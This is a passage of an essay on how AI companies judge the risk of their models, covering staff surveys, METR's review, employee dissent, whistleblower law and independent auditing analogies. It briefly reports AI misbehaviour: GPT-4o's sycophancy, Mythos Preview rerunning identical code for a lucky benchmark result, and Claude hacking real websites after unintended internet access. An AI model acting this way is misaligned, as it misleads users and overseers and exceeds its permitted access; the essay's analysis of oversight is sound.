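The missing tasks also make it hard to tell whether developers now judge their own speed better. METR has since gathered other evidence, including a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how they use AI at work, according to its account of its first Frontier Risk Report. Survey answers can show how people use the tools, but they aren't a reliable measure of time saved if respondents misjudge their speed as the 2025 developers did.

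Anthropic treats its own staff's figures with some caution. The company's engineers each produced about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Technical staff who gave estimates said, on average, that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the company's overall rate of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

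### The survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic relied on staff impressions more directly in February 2026, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. It surveyed 16 members of its technical staff, asking whether better scaffolding and tools were more than 50 percent likely to make the model a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months.

Three months earlier, Anthropic had asked a similar question about the previous model, Opus 4.5, and reported that none of 18 employees, including some of the model's heaviest users, thought it could do the job. For Opus 4.6, the company included people from general research and infrastructure roles, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. Some respondents may therefore have known the model less well.

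Eleven of the 16 said a replacement was unlikely within three months, three said it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Several of these last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could manage a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then gave the result as 0 of 16.

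Asking people to explain a contradictory answer is sensible, but Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers suggested that the model was dangerous. Some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the question, perhaps by imagining a more capable researcher than Anthropic meant. Suppose two people in each group had misread it. Correcting all four answers would leave the number suggesting danger at five, but correcting only the two from the group of five would reduce it to three.

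Respondents thought Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for much entry-level work but lacked taste, lost track of large codebases and struggled to revise its plans. Their estimates of how much it increased their productivity ranged from 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent. Such a wide range could mean that their jobs were very different or that they had little idea how to answer.

Much as MacKenzie's account would lead one to expect, the doubts became less visible from one document to the next. The system card printed the original answers and described a "gray zone" in which the company could not tell how far the model was from the threshold. Anthropic's risk report for the same month stated that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, and rated the risk from automated research "very low". Its executive summary described the model as "far from" being able to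 fully automate such research. These statements can all be true, because automating the company's entire research effort is much harder than replacing one junior employee. But someone who read only the summary would not learn that five of 16 employees had initially answered yes.

If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed a certain level of security, which it already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals. The company decided to write that case anyway, which made the survey less important to the release and reduced the pressure on staff to answer no. The risk report still depended heavily on their answers.

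### METR's criticisms

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) concludes that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's reviewers saw the survey questions and a summary of the follow-up conversations.

The most serious problem was that the lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 45 percent had to give the same answer as one who thought it was zero. If all 16 had thought the chance was 45 percent, that would have been alarming, but Anthropic could still have reported a unanimous no.

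The wording may also have encouraged employees to answer no. The survey's title named the stricter level of safeguards that a yes would suggest was needed, and its introduction said the answers would help decide whether to rule that level out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these minor issues and found no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five employees it contacted afterward. But people can feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form.

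One of the five never directly answered the question about the threshold, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but it had still counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people eventually put the chance below 50 percent and one did not answer.

METR also questioned what a sound survey could have established. A model that can't replace a researcher might still speed up research dramatically by running all the experiments while people choose the direction. The company could therefore misjudge the danger even if every respondent was right about the threshold.

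METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR added that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Anthropic's staff seem to have been right, but much of the evidence that persuaded METR didn't exist when the company released the model.

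### What 16 answers can show

Suppose Anthropic had chosen the 16 people at random, they had answered independently, and all had said no the first time. If a fraction *p* of comparable staff would say yes, the chance of 16 noes would be (1 − *p*)¹⁶, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 17 percent. The survey would therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, only that no more than about 17 percent of staff thought the model could replace a junior researcher.

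That limit assumes a perfect survey. It rises to 18 percent if the person who didn't answer is left out, and to 26 percent if that person is counted as a yes. The original answers, five yeses out of 16, are consistent with a true share anywhere between 11 and 59 percent. So how Anthropic handled those five people mattered more than the choice of sample.

The calculation also assumes that the respondents' errors are independent, which is unlikely for people who work for the same company, talk to each other and use the same model. The standard formula for the effective number of independent judges is

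*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's error has variance *σ*², the average of *n* independent errors has variance *σ*²/*n*. When the errors are correlated, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, so the average is only as precise as one from proportionally fewer people. With 16 judges and a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is 8.5, and the result is 1.9.

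| Correlation between errors | Effective number of judges | Share of yes answers that 0 of 16 can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | Up to 17% |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | Up to 37% |
| 0.25 | 3.4 | Up to 59% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | Up to 80% |

The last column is a rough guide, because it treats the effective number as the number of people surveyed. Nobody has measured the correlation at Anthropic, so 0.5 is only an illustration. The formula also concerns shared errors, not shared answers. If the model plainly couldn't do the job, 16 people could all say so and be right.

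METR recommended a larger sample, which would reduce random error but do much less to reduce the errors employees share. As more people answer, the effective number of independent judges approaches 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, Anthropic could survey all of its more than 5,000 employees and still have the equivalent of two independent judges. With a correlation of 0.1, surveying 100 people would give it about nine, and no sample size would give it more than ten. A company would gain more by adding a few people whose errors are likely to be different, such as outside researchers who have used the model for months.

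### How Anthropic judged later models

METR expected Anthropic to correct the description of the missing answer and to specify that respondents had considered only "modest" improvements to the scaffolding. It wrote an updated review assuming these corrections and published it alongside the original. It also recommended using neutral wording and adding either an answer such as "<1% chance" or a box where people could enter any percentage.

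Anthropic ran its next survey before METR's review was public, asking 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of becoming one with three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic published these answers without first discussing them with the respondents. This was an improvement, although the company also told readers that it suspected discussion would lower the numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6.

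Five of 18 is close to the original five of 16, even though Mythos Preview was far more capable than Opus 4.6. The samples may have been too small to detect a change. Staff may also have raised their standard for a junior researcher as they got used to better models, or the people in the second survey may have been harder to impress. Whatever the reason, the survey isn't much use as a warning if its results barely change when the model improves greatly.

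Anthropic considered the survey consistent with its view that Mythos Preview could not replace a junior researcher. In *Claude Mythos The System Card*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that consistency was the wrong test, because Anthropic needed evidence that would be hard to explain if the model could do the job. The survey didn't provide that evidence, since five of the 18 people surveyed gave at least even odds that the model could.

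By then, however, the decision rested mostly on the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgment rather than the survey. The officer had talked to employees and watched how they worked. A junior replacement also would not have crossed the company's rewritten threshold. Anthropic admitted that it was "inherently difficult" to show outsiders the basis for this judgment, and published several examples of the model's mistakes instead.

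In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model so far, was still well below its human engineers, and reported that METR's testing supported this. By August, the company said it had less confidence in that assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

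The August risk report included a numerical test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8 percent. The score is easier to compare over time than staff impressions, but someone still has to decide how much a result means. Mythos 5, for example, scored lower than Mythos Preview even though it was supposed to be more capable.

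### OpenAI's flattering model

In April 2025, OpenAI's metrics for an update to GPT-4o were reassuring, but some of its testers were uneasy. OpenAI released the update, which made the model sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. The model validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and explained the mistake in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025).

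OpenAI had changed several things at once, including adding a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought this reward had weakened the one that normally kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, the update did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy.

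Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The metrics were good, however, and OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. The testers had noticed a real problem that nobody had thought to measure, and OpenAI later described its decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on checks and to let volunteers try some updates before release. Nothing in its account suggests that the mission influenced the decision, and a company could have made the same mistake just by trusting numbers more than impressions.

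When the evidence conflicted, OpenAI trusted the metrics over its testers' impressions, while Anthropic relied on staff impressions of Opus 4.6 after the model had passed most of the tests. Both companies chose the evidence that favored release. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic had good reason to distrust its tests, which covered only short tasks. But if a company regularly changes which kind of evidence it trusts depending on the conclusion that evidence supports, something other than the quality of the evidence is probably affecting the choice.

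### What insiders know and what they miss

Staff know things about a model that would be very hard to learn from a test score. In one example that Anthropic published, Mythos Preview had finished speeding up some code and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly reruns of identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. A benchmark might have recorded only the best time. An engineer who watched this would learn not to trust the model with a research project. Similar information, including examples of mistakes and usage data that Anthropic shared privately, led METR's reviewers to think the risk was lower.

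This knowledge is a strong reason to ask insiders, but it doesn't remove the errors they share. Enthusiasm can bias two of their judgments in opposite directions. Someone who is excited about AI may overestimate what a model can do, as METR's developers did in 2025, and so be too quick to say it could replace a colleague. If Anthropic's staff had this bias, their doubts about Opus 4.6 would be more convincing. But the same person may want the model released, or trust the company's safeguards too much, and so be too quick to say there was nothing to worry about. The survey can't show which influence was stronger.

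Insiders can also be wrong about their own safeguards, even when their own records contain the facts. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", citing its filters among the protections. It later discovered that the filters had been off for contractors for eleven months. The Next Web reports that a setting meant only for internal use had disabled the blocking and the logging, so nobody was reviewing the traffic that the filters should have caught. Anthropic then searched the old conversations with another model and read the 62 flagged ones that it could not attribute to its own teams or to deliberate testing. It found no clearly concerning misuse, but still gave a less favorable assessment in August.

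Even unbiased staff could have made the mistake in the February assessment. The staff who wrote it assumed that a safeguard was working because they had seen no sign of trouble, but the fault that disabled the safeguard had also disabled the log that would have shown the problem.

Mowshowitz raises a similar problem with the August report's claim that staff would probably notice severe misalignment. In one evaluation, Claude had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic's staff didn't notice until events at OpenAI that summer prompted them to review their records.

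## Whether a shared mission brings out dissent or silences it

An employee who notices a danger can prevent harm only by telling someone who will act on it. Research on groups supports two conflicting predictions about how commitment affects whether people speak up. One is that committed members keep quiet because they value their colleagues' approval and the group's good name. The other is that they object more than anyone else because they care most about what happens to the group.

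### Why employees keep quiet

*Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) defines its title phrase as the widespread withholding of information about problems by employees. The paper describes this as a collective habit, not just individual timidity. After seeing what happens to colleagues who complain, employees compare notes and come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or useless. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly.

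Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were also part-time business students. Thirty-four of them (85 percent) had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about something they thought was important, and only about half said they were generally comfortable raising concerns at work. The most common reason for silence was fear of being seen as a complainer and damaging valued relationships. A man at a nonprofit said of dealing with project directors, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything."

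This research suggests that dissent could be harder to voice in a close-knit company with a noble purpose than in an ordinary one. People whose friends all work for the same cause have more relationships to lose by speaking up, and colleagues may take an objection as a sign of weak commitment.

Whether a shared mission brings out dissent or silences it depends partly on what Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, called team psychological safety. This is a shared belief that members can take social risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan, without the team punishing or embarrassing them. Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company and found that teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from experience. According to a summary of the paper, the term does not mean cohesiveness, which can suppress disagreement.

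The idea has a large literature behind it. Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, pooled 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people. But the literature relies heavily on self-reports. *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* covered 217 studies, all of which used them and none of which observed behavior. Someone who feels safe on an ordinary day may still say nothing when an objection would make the company cancel a launch.

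### When committed members object

The psychologist Dominic Packer developed the main theory behind the opposite prediction, that a shared mission brings out dissent. People who identify strongly with a group usually follow its norms more closely than others do. Packer argued that they become more willing than others to challenge a norm when they think it is harming the group, because they would rather dissent than let the harm continue. *Loyal Deviance* (Packer and Chasteen, 2010) supported the theory with four studies.

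*The interactive influence of conscientiousness and openness to experience on dissent* (Packer, 2010) combined some of the same data with data from a similar experiment, for a total of 145 students at the University of Toronto. The students rated how strongly they identified with the university. Packer told them either that 84 percent of their fellow students had fairly positive attitudes toward plagiarism or that 84 percent wanted limits on free speech on campus. He randomly assigned some to write about how this norm could harm the university as a whole, and others about how it could harm individual students. All then rated how willing they were to oppose the norm publicly, for example by giving a speech or writing to a student newspaper.

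Among students who had written about harm to the university, willingness to dissent was 0.31 points higher for each extra point of identification, both measured on six-point scales. Among those who had written about harm to individuals, it was 0.15 points lower, which could have been chance. By a rough conversion, the difference between these two slopes explained about 7 percent of the variation that other factors did not. The effect is real but modest, and it concerns what students said they would do about a norm that few of them had any stake in.

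Packer also found that commitment and conscientiousness don't guarantee independent thinking. Conscientious students were more willing to dissent only if they were also open to new ideas. In a small experiment with a simulated chat room, only about a third of students disagreed with peers who praised campus drinking, even though they risked almost nothing by speaking up.

In *Loyal rebels?*, Dahling and Gutworth (2017) tested the theory at work, where people can lose their jobs for dissenting. They studied well-meant rule-breaking, such as ignoring a procedure that hurts customers. Working adults who identified with their employer broke rules in this way more often only when a conflict between the rules and a better standard made them uncomfortable. Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether identification increases such behavior, decreases it or makes no difference, and this condition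 may explain why.

Strong commitment can also lead people to keep quiet about a problem they see. Bükün (2021), in *The Role of Emotions and Group Identification in Decision to Dissent*, describes "uneasy conformity", where committed members recognize that a norm is harmful but follow it because the consequences of objecting would be too serious. In his two studies at a Turkish university, people who identified strongly with the university were no more likely than others to feel conflict with a norm that threatened its image.

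Concern for a group's reputation can also discourage dissent. Ashokkumar et al. (2019) studied how members of political parties react to a fellow member's wrongdoing. When the wrongdoing was still private, strongly committed members were reluctant to report it publicly, and some were willing to consider tampering with evidence to protect the party. A later paper by Packer, *On not airing our dirty laundry*, concludes that strongly committed members criticize their group less when rival groups are involved. AI companies constantly compare themselves with their rivals, so their staff may criticize more freely in internal meetings than in public.

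Packer's theory doesn't specify what counts as harm to the group, and at an AI company the mission narrative largely determines that. An employee who thinks a rushed test endangers the mission has a reason to object to the rush, but one who thinks falling behind OpenAI endangers the mission has an equally strong reason to object to a delay. Commitment to the mission could therefore produce plenty of dissent without making the company's safety judgments stricter.

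### What happens when the doubters leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of an organization that is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, so it gives them more reason to try complaining. But the people who notice a decline first and mind it most are often the first to go, so the organization loses those who would have complained most effectively.

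Suppose 30 percent of a company's staff doubt its approach to safety. Each year 30 percent of the doubters and 10 percent of everyone else leave, and the company hires nobody.

| Years passed | Doubters as a share of staff | Chance that five randomly chosen reviewers include no doubter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 17% |
| 1 | 25% | 24% |
| 3 | 17% | 40% |
| 5 | 11% | 56% |

In this example, most review panels would be unanimous after five years, even though nobody changes their mind or feels afraid to speak. New employees could slow the change if they had doubts, or speed it up if the company selected people who already agreed with it.

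OpenAI has lost people in roughly this way. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and Jan Leike later joined them after his team at OpenAI lost its struggle for computing power. These departures moved potential objectors from OpenAI to a rival whose strategy they preferred. This could be one reason Jacob Coxon, who worked at both companies, thought Anthropic's staff took the danger more seriously.

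Hirschman also explained why some doubters stay too long. A customer can escape a bad product by no longer buying it, but an official who resigns still has to live with the consequences of the government's wars. As things get worse, such officials may become more convinced that they must stay to prevent something worse still. Hirschman had in mind American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. He thought their colleagues had got used to their objections and could easily discount them. An employee who thinks AI could kill everyone is in a similar position, since leaving the company wouldn't protect them.

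### The revolt against OpenAI's board

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and only one of the directors who had removed him stayed on the board.

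This was the most effective employee dissent in the industry's history, and it fits Packer's theory well. Staff thought the board was destroying their organization, and they openly defied it. According to the letter, directors had told the company's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". So both sides could claim to be defending the same mission.

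Money is an equally good explanation. The crisis threatened a planned sale of employees' shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft had also offered to hire everyone, which made the threat to leave much safer. Many signers had little stock they could sell yet, because OpenAI had roughly doubled in size that year, but their future grants would also have lost value.

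Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, gave several reasons why staff signed the letter in a 2024 podcast interview. She said that they had been told the company would end unless Altman returned, that some were about to make a lot of money while others loved their team or needed their job, and that people were afraid to oppose Altman. Toner had been on the losing side, but her account suggests that a nearly unanimous letter can express some employees' dissent while hiding that of others. Employees who agreed with the board had strong reasons to sign, or at least to say nothing.

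The revolt showed that employees could overturn a decision by the body responsible for overseeing the company's mission. It doesn't show how staff would respond to a dangerous model. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that a law firm's review had attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety.

### Agreements not to criticize

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize it or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose stock they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he estimated that his stock made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

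Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to earned stock, though Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their stock and released most of them from the promise. Kokotajlo's refusal is strong evidence that conviction can overcome a very large financial incentive. But an unknown number of others had signed and kept quiet, and the company changed its policy only after the terms became public.

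Anthropic had used similar promises in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that routine use of them conflicted with the company's mission, and said that Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. He blamed ambiguous wording for confusion about whether people could disclose the terms, but some former employees disputed this. In its October 2024 safety framework, Anthropic promised that no such clause would prevent people from raising safety concerns or mentioning the clause.

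These terms worsened the effect Hirschman described. When a doubter leaves, the company loses a critic, but the public and the remaining staff may at least learn why the doubter left. A promise of silence prevents that. Confidentiality agreements can still limit what people learn, and they are why Mrinank Sharma can't share the internal documents behind his complaint.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let employees anonymously contact the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their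 names.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. It published its policy on raising concerns that October, and California later required large developers to offer an anonymous channel. The signers can claim some credit, but an earlier California bill already included whistleblower protections when their letter appeared. The letter is not known to have changed any decision about a model.

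### The dissent of 2026

Employees had become much bolder by July 28, 2026, when more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately pace automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that the count later passed 1,300. The signers wanted the US government to back an international effort. They could sign without accusing their own employer of anything, which made it easier than asking a manager to delay a model.

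OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer while they investigated their models' hacking incidents. Nolan attributes the pauses partly to growing concern among staff and others, but a company that had just learned its model had broken into another business would have had reason to pause anyway. The effect was also limited, because on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

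Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 7, and two senior colleagues publicly supported parts of his warning. Evan Hubinger replied to Coxon with his blunt post about extinction, in which he also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that studies how to oversee AI systems, posted in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies keep going because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

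These posts are good evidence that some committed employees will say alarming things under their own names while still employed at the company. But Hubinger's statement about extinction was consistent with Anthropic's official beliefs, and Amodei had expressed similar fears. Coxon made the harder charge that neither company was acting responsibly. An employee who says that AI is dangerous breaks with colleagues much less than one who says they should not have trained or released a particular model. It is also hard to identify a decision that changed because of Coxon's resignation or the posts, though Amodei called for slower development the same month.

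Researchers had clearer success in politics. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reported in October that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. OpenAI had also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. Employees said they had helped move the company away from resisting regulation.

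An OpenAI spokesperson said that rapid progress in the technology ultimately drove the company's policy positions. People close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to a political backlash and closer scrutiny of safety incidents. The researchers probably had some influence, because they could credibly threaten to leave, which Hirschman thought made complaints effective. Top AI researchers are so scarce that some can command pay in the hundreds of millions of dollars. One OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep them.

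Few employees have that much bargaining power. On October 1, OpenAI fired three people for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Curi took the dismissals as a sign that the company would tolerate only so much dissent. A company needs to protect dangerous information, but employees who can't tell which rule their colleagues broke may decide it is safer to say less.

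The most direct challenge to safety judgments came in November. For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought researchers would solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profits first or felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

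If Marks is also right that concern rises with seniority, the split may be between senior researchers and executives. This would resemble MacKenzie's certainty trough, with executives in the place of the confident officials. But two dozen sources can't show how common a view is among thousands of employees, and people with strong doubts are more likely to talk to a reporter.

OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic pointed to its pretraining delay and said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Both companies moved in the direction the worried employees wanted. Neither said that staff objections were the reason, and nobody has shown that an objection stopped a particular release.

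The 2026 episodes fit Packer's prediction better than a prediction of silence, since many people who believed in the mission spoke up. They also fit the research on reputation, because employees used their own names mostly to warn about the technology, the industry or politics, while doubts about particular unreleased models reached the public mainly through unnamed sources. Confidentiality rules could explain that difference just as well as loyalty.

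### Protections for people who speak up

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, so they offer little help to an employee who thinks a legal release could be disastrous. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, fills part of this gap. It forbids developers of the most powerful models from punishing a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe, and reports, that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, or that the developer has violated SB 53. Developers also can't use contracts to prevent such reports.

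The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and send monthly updates to each person who uses it. They must also tell their officers and directors about the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter. The monthly updates could help with the sense of futility that Morrison and Milliken described, because employees would find out whether anyone had looked into their concern.

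The law has large gaps. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who notices a problem may therefore have no protection, and contractors have none. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to journalists or the public. Its definition of catastrophe requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Someone who publicly criticizes a company's overall strategy, as Coxon did, would have to rely on other laws and the employer's restraint.

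Company policies give staff some ways to raise concerns. OpenAI has a hotline, and Anthropic's framework lets staff anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer. But that officer also helps make the safety decisions an employee might want to challenge, so staff may reasonably prefer a channel to the board or to someone outside the company.

### Measuring concerns that nobody reports

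Public letters, resignations and counts of internal reports can't show how often employees keep quiet. In a study of hospital units published in 1996, Edmondson expected better-run teams to make fewer medication errors but found they had higher recorded error rates. She concluded that their members were probably more willing to report mistakes. Similarly, if two AI teams each reported 20 concerns in a year, but one had noticed 25 and the other 100, the first kept quiet about 20 percent of its concerns and the second about 80 percent.

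Testing the two predictions requires knowing how many concerns staff had and how many they raised. An outside body could ask a random sample of staff whether they had doubted the safety of a system in the past three months, whom they told and what happened next, or why they told nobody. It should ask separately how strongly they believe in the mission and how much stock they hold, and compare people in similar jobs. If the silence theory is right, believers should withhold a larger share of their concerns than equally well-informed colleagues. If Packer is right, they should withhold a smaller share, at least when they think the problem threatens the mission.

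Survey researchers have a method that requires little trust, which helps if employees doubt a promise of anonymity. Each person is asked whether they have withheld a serious concern. They privately flip a coin, answer "yes" on heads, and answer truthfully on tails, so nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means. If a fraction *p* of staff have withheld a concern, the expected share of "yes" answers is ½ + *p*/2. A result of 60 percent would imply that about 20 percent had kept quiet. The coin adds a lot of noise, so even with 1,000 respondents the estimate would be uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way.

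Investigators could check whether employees speak up by studying known failures instead of relying on employees' general impressions of themselves. After Anthropic discovered the lapse in its contractor filters, for example, an outside reviewer could have asked everyone who worked near the filters whether they had noticed anything odd and what they did about it. Over enough incidents, the answers would show how often somebody noticed a problem and said nothing.

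From 2027, SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish an annual summary of the whistleblower reports that office receives. The summary will cover only reports from people who contacted the state. Companies could also publish how many concerns came through their internal channels, how many of those changed a decision, and how many of the people who raised them were still employed a year later.

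## Whether independent judges do better

Employees at AI companies can object to a release, but its advocates still decide what to do about the objection. An alternative is to have people with no stake in the project make the judgment, or at least check it. Governments have tried this with factories, nuclear plants, spacecraft and airliners. The best evidence comes from factories, because researchers tested the idea there in a randomized trial.

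### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to have a private firm audit their emissions every year. The rules required audit teams to recertify every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the state disqualify a firm that filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the results were unreliable. An audit often cost less than the tests it was supposed to include, so some auditors were probably not doing the tests.

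In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for a random half of 473 plants. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. That was enough to do the work properly, while other plants reported paying about 24,000. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, paying the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

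Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a plant met the legal limit in 29 percent of cases, often with a figure just below the limit. The new system cut such false reports by 80 percent. Plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Plants apparently expected the regulator to get accurate reports from then on.

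Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully about plants that had not hired them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

The researchers changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each one helped. They argue that each change depended on the others to work. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the tests, and repeating tests would do little if lenient auditors kept winning customers. The repeat visits made systematic cheating risky, because an auditor who faked ten readings had an 89 percent chance of having at least one checked.

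The trial is a less certain guide to AI companies. Many of the auditors in Gujarat knew their reports were false, whereas the main worry about AI staff is that they sincerely misjudge the danger. The colleges could also measure the same chimney with the same instruments. No instrument measures whether a model is misaligned, so a second evaluator can repeat a test but can't confirm what the result means. And the plants had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity.

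### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 the US Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging civilian nuclear power and keeping it safe. By the early 1970s, critics thought the commission's enthusiasm for nuclear power was weakening its safety rules. At hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as well as the commission assumed, and critics accused it of suppressing such doubts.

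Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and assigned safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate agency. Safety was one motive, but after the 1973 oil embargo the government also wanted an agency that could concentrate on increasing the energy supply.

Congress gave the new regulator different responsibilities, but much of its staff came from the old commission and brought their habits with them. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, Kemeny's investigators found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived, for example in a reluctance to apply new safety standards to existing plants. In Japan, the nuclear safety agency was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power before the Fukushima accident.

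A regulator responsible only for safety may also become too strict, because the public will blame it for an accident but give it little credit for the electricity from plants it approves. Congress evidently came to share this concern, since in 2024 it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

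### Technical authority at NASA

The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle program for much of their funding. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the wing that foam had hit, but managers did not obtain them. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe.

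The board recommended a separate technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority would be able to waive technical requirements, so shuttle managers would lose the power they had used before Challenger to waive the launch restriction on damaged seals.

NASA created the authority, then in 2006 moved much of it to the engineering departments of its field centers. That June, the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam could come off parts of the fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. They accepted his decision, partly because the crew could take shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely in July.

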